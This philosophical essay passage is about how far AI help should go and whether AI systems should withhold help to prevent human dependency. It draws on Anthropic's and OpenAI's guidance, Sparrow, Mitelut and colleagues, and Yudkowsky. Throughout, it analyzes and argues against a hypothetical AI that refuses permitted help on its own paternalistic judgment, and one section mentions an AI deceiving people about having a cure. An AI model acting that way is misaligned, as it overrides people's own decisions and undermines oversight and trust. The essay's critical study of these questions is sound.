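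Keeping help reversible makes this kind of testing safer. A country could keep some people trained in surgery and farming, much as it keeps a fire brigade on days without fires. It could also use several independent AI suppliers and hold regular drills in which volunteers manage without AI. These precautions would take resources, though many people would probably enjoy learning the skills. The precautions would also reduce the damage if the AI failed for some other reason.

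### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models about reliance

AI companies already have to decide how far their products should let people rely on them. Anthropic's main guidance for its Claude models, which it also uses in training, is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It tells Claude not to foster reliance on itself if this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude should simply provide it. The situation changes if the person has said they want to improve their own skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support too.

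The document also warns against too much caution. It tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and treats paternalism as disrespectful. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'", because failing to help usually has a downside, even if it is sometimes worth accepting. That rules out refusing by default whenever evidence is missing.

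Asking what someone would endorse on reflection leaves the decision with that person, at least in principle. In practice, Claude often has to guess the answer, and if it is confident in its guess, it can end up politely overruling them. In the constitution's examples, Claude is meant to rely on what people have said they want or what it can reasonably infer, which reduces this risk. Adapted preferences are also a problem, since someone who has become dependent might endorse their dependence even after careful thought.

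OpenAI has started to frame its guidance in terms of human agency. Its *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to maximize users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. In October 2026, the company reorganized the document around five values, including human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and the new version adds default behaviors to do this.

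These words could justify different answers to the same request. A finished tax return helps someone act today, while a lesson on tax law helps them understand it next year. The change may also be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases.

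OpenAI has been clearer about who should decide. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. OpenAI wants them to follow instructions within set limits because it values human autonomy. An AI that withheld help to improve people's character would be doing what this policy was meant to prevent.

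Both companies wrote their guidance for assistants that people can stop using. Someone who disagrees with Claude about what is in their genuine interest can switch to ChatGPT or do the task alone. If one AI supplied nearly everything, its judgment about which kinds of reliance are acceptable would matter far more.

### Who controls the supply

The philosopher Robert Sparrow would object to such an AI whether it gave help or refused it. His paper *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) draws on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which someone dominates other people if they can interfere in those people's choices without having to consider what those people see as their own interests. This is true even if they never use the power or want to. A dog with a kind owner is dominated in this sense, because it can run through the whole house only for as long as the owner allows it.

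Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Those who hold it must listen and give reasons, and the people affected must be able to stop them if the reasons fail to convince. He thinks a friendly AI that asked people what they want and then carried it out would not meet this standard, because a superintelligent AI could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so people would still depend on its goodwill. Even a promise that it will never want to harm us is not enough for him, because it would still be able to harm us.

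If Sparrow is right, unlimited help from such an AI doesn't make people free. But withholding help would worsen one problem he describes. People who know that a powerful party might turn against them try to please it, as pets do, and find it harder to plan their lives. An AI that judged each person's character before deciding how much to give them would give them a reason to try to please it every day. Unconditional help would give people less reason to flatter the AI, though they still couldn't stop it from changing its mind.

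Sparrow concludes that we should reconsider whether to build superintelligent AI at all. A less drastic conclusion would follow if people could keep some real control, such as the power to replace the AI or take their business elsewhere. Whether they could keep it over an AI much smarter than they are is a technical question, and Sparrow takes his pessimistic answer from the researchers he criticizes. If those researchers are wrong, the remedies for the Gulf citizens' political dependency, such as legal rights to the help, would be useful here too, as would a way to contest any refusal.

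Mitelut and colleagues come close to the opposite view. They argue that an AI should protect people's agency as a separate goal, even when this conflicts with what people currently want, because the AI can change what they want. They also argue that AI systems will increasingly have to judge the effects on agency themselves, since people won't be able to. Their proposed AI would choose the action a that gives the highest value of

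E(a) + K(a)

Here E is how well the AI expects people to judge the action, given what they intend, and K is the total value of the goals they could still reach afterward. A goal that becomes harder to reach counts for less in K. Suppose a woman has two goals worth 5 each, playing the cello and managing her own money. If an AI takes over her accounts, the cello rises to 9 because she has more time, and managing her own money falls to 2. Without any penalty, the total rises from 10 to 11. If managing her own money counts for nothing because it became harder, K falls to 9, and the AI has a reason not to take over. With a heavy enough penalty, no benefit could make up for a loss of agency.

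A commenter on the forum post objected that people typically value having several good options, so an AI that learned our values well would protect our agency anyway. The reply in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* was that human values are flexible and that biology sets no firm limit on how far they can shift. An AI that followed our values as they changed might follow them until we no longer cared about having options.

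That is a good reason to watch for changes in what people want, but it doesn't justify withholding much help. Mitelut and colleagues define agency partly as having the means to reach one's goals, and hungry or sick people can reach few of theirs. An AI that maximized K would therefore usually feed and treat them. As a practical shortcut, Mitelut and colleagues suggest checking an AI's actions against basic human rights, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes food and medical care. Their proposal would leave the woman in charge of her accounts, perhaps against her wishes, but would give little support to an AI that refused her medicine.

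Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubts that the amount of help matters most. His *Free to Optimize* (2009) describes two ways strong help can harm people. It can cut the link between what they choose and what happens to them, or they can come to trust it so much that they stop using their own strength. He cites children with huge trust funds as an example, but notes that not all of them turn out badly.

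In his main example, an AI wants a woman to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. In a sense her effort made no difference, even though she seems to have done almost everything herself, because if she had been the sort of person to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given her the whole million. A second AI gives her $1,000,000 outright and leaves the rest to her.

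| What she earns | Total with the AI that tops her up | Total with the AI that gives a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

An AI that cuts its help by a dollar for every dollar a woman earns resembles a negative income tax that takes back all her earnings. An AI that gives her far more, and keeps giving it whatever she earns, resembles a plain cash transfer. The second leaves her more in control, because earning money makes her better off. If Yudkowsky is right, giving less doesn't necessarily protect people's agency better, and an AI can give a great deal as long as something they care about still depends on them.

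Yudkowsky also considers whether an AI could keep people trying by pretending that it won't rescue them. He rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. An AI that had a cure and claimed to have none would deceive people in the same way, so an AI that withholds help would have to do so openly.

He himself suggests a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. People would pray to a god who might answer, he writes, but they don't pray to gravity, which makes no exceptions. They learn how it works and build airplanes. A public rule that everyone gets food and medicine, and that the AI answers questions in whatever form people choose, would be a bit like gravity, while an AI that decided case by case who needed a struggle would be more like the god. One commenter replied that rules covering everything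 people care about might be so complicated that they amounted to another mind in charge. That is a serious problem for a complete set of rules, but much less of one for a guarantee of food and medicine.

### Whether an AI with better evidence must justify itself

Suppose an AI has followed millions of people and is 60 percent sure that unlimited help will make them dependent. That is well above the 25 percent threshold, and the AI may be right. Making it wait until people with much worse information agree might seem absurd.

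Doctors sometimes refuse what a patient wants, such as antibiotics for a cold, even if the patient doesn't understand why. We accept this partly because other doctors can check the evidence, the patient can get a second opinion, and a medical board can punish a doctor who refuses for bad reasons. Accepting a refusal from an AI that nobody could check or replace would require much more trust than accepting one from a doctor.

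Better evidence also answers only part of the question, because the threshold for withholding help depends on how bad dependency is compared with the suffering that help would relieve. If the risk of dependency is 60 percent, someone who rates its harm at 15 instead of 40 would put the threshold at 67 percent and ask for the help. The AI can tell her what dependency is like, but having more facts doesn't entitle it to decide how much she should mind.

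An AI that is right but can't show why looks the same from the outside as one that is mistaken. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that, because training is imperfect, a version of Claude could have mistaken views or harmful values without knowing it. They therefore want it not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident in its reasoning. The same caution applies to an AI that is confident people would be better off with less help.

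The AI could still earn trust without explaining everything it knows. It could write down in advance which of a thousand volunteers will be unable to give up its help after two years, and let independent researchers check. People can check such predictions without following the reasoning behind them. A record of accurate predictions is also safer to rely on than a persuasive argument, since a sufficiently capable AI might talk people into almost anything.

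An AI that wanted to withhold help to prevent dependency would have to make its case before people became dependent, while they could still refuse the help or manage without it. Some might hear the evidence, ask for the help anyway and end up worse off, which is a drawback of leaving the decision to them. The AI could keep warning them, keep its help easy to give up, and teach anyone who wanted to learn. An emergency might justify more, as when a bystander sees a man step onto a collapsing bridge, but dependency that builds up over years leaves plenty of time for a warning.
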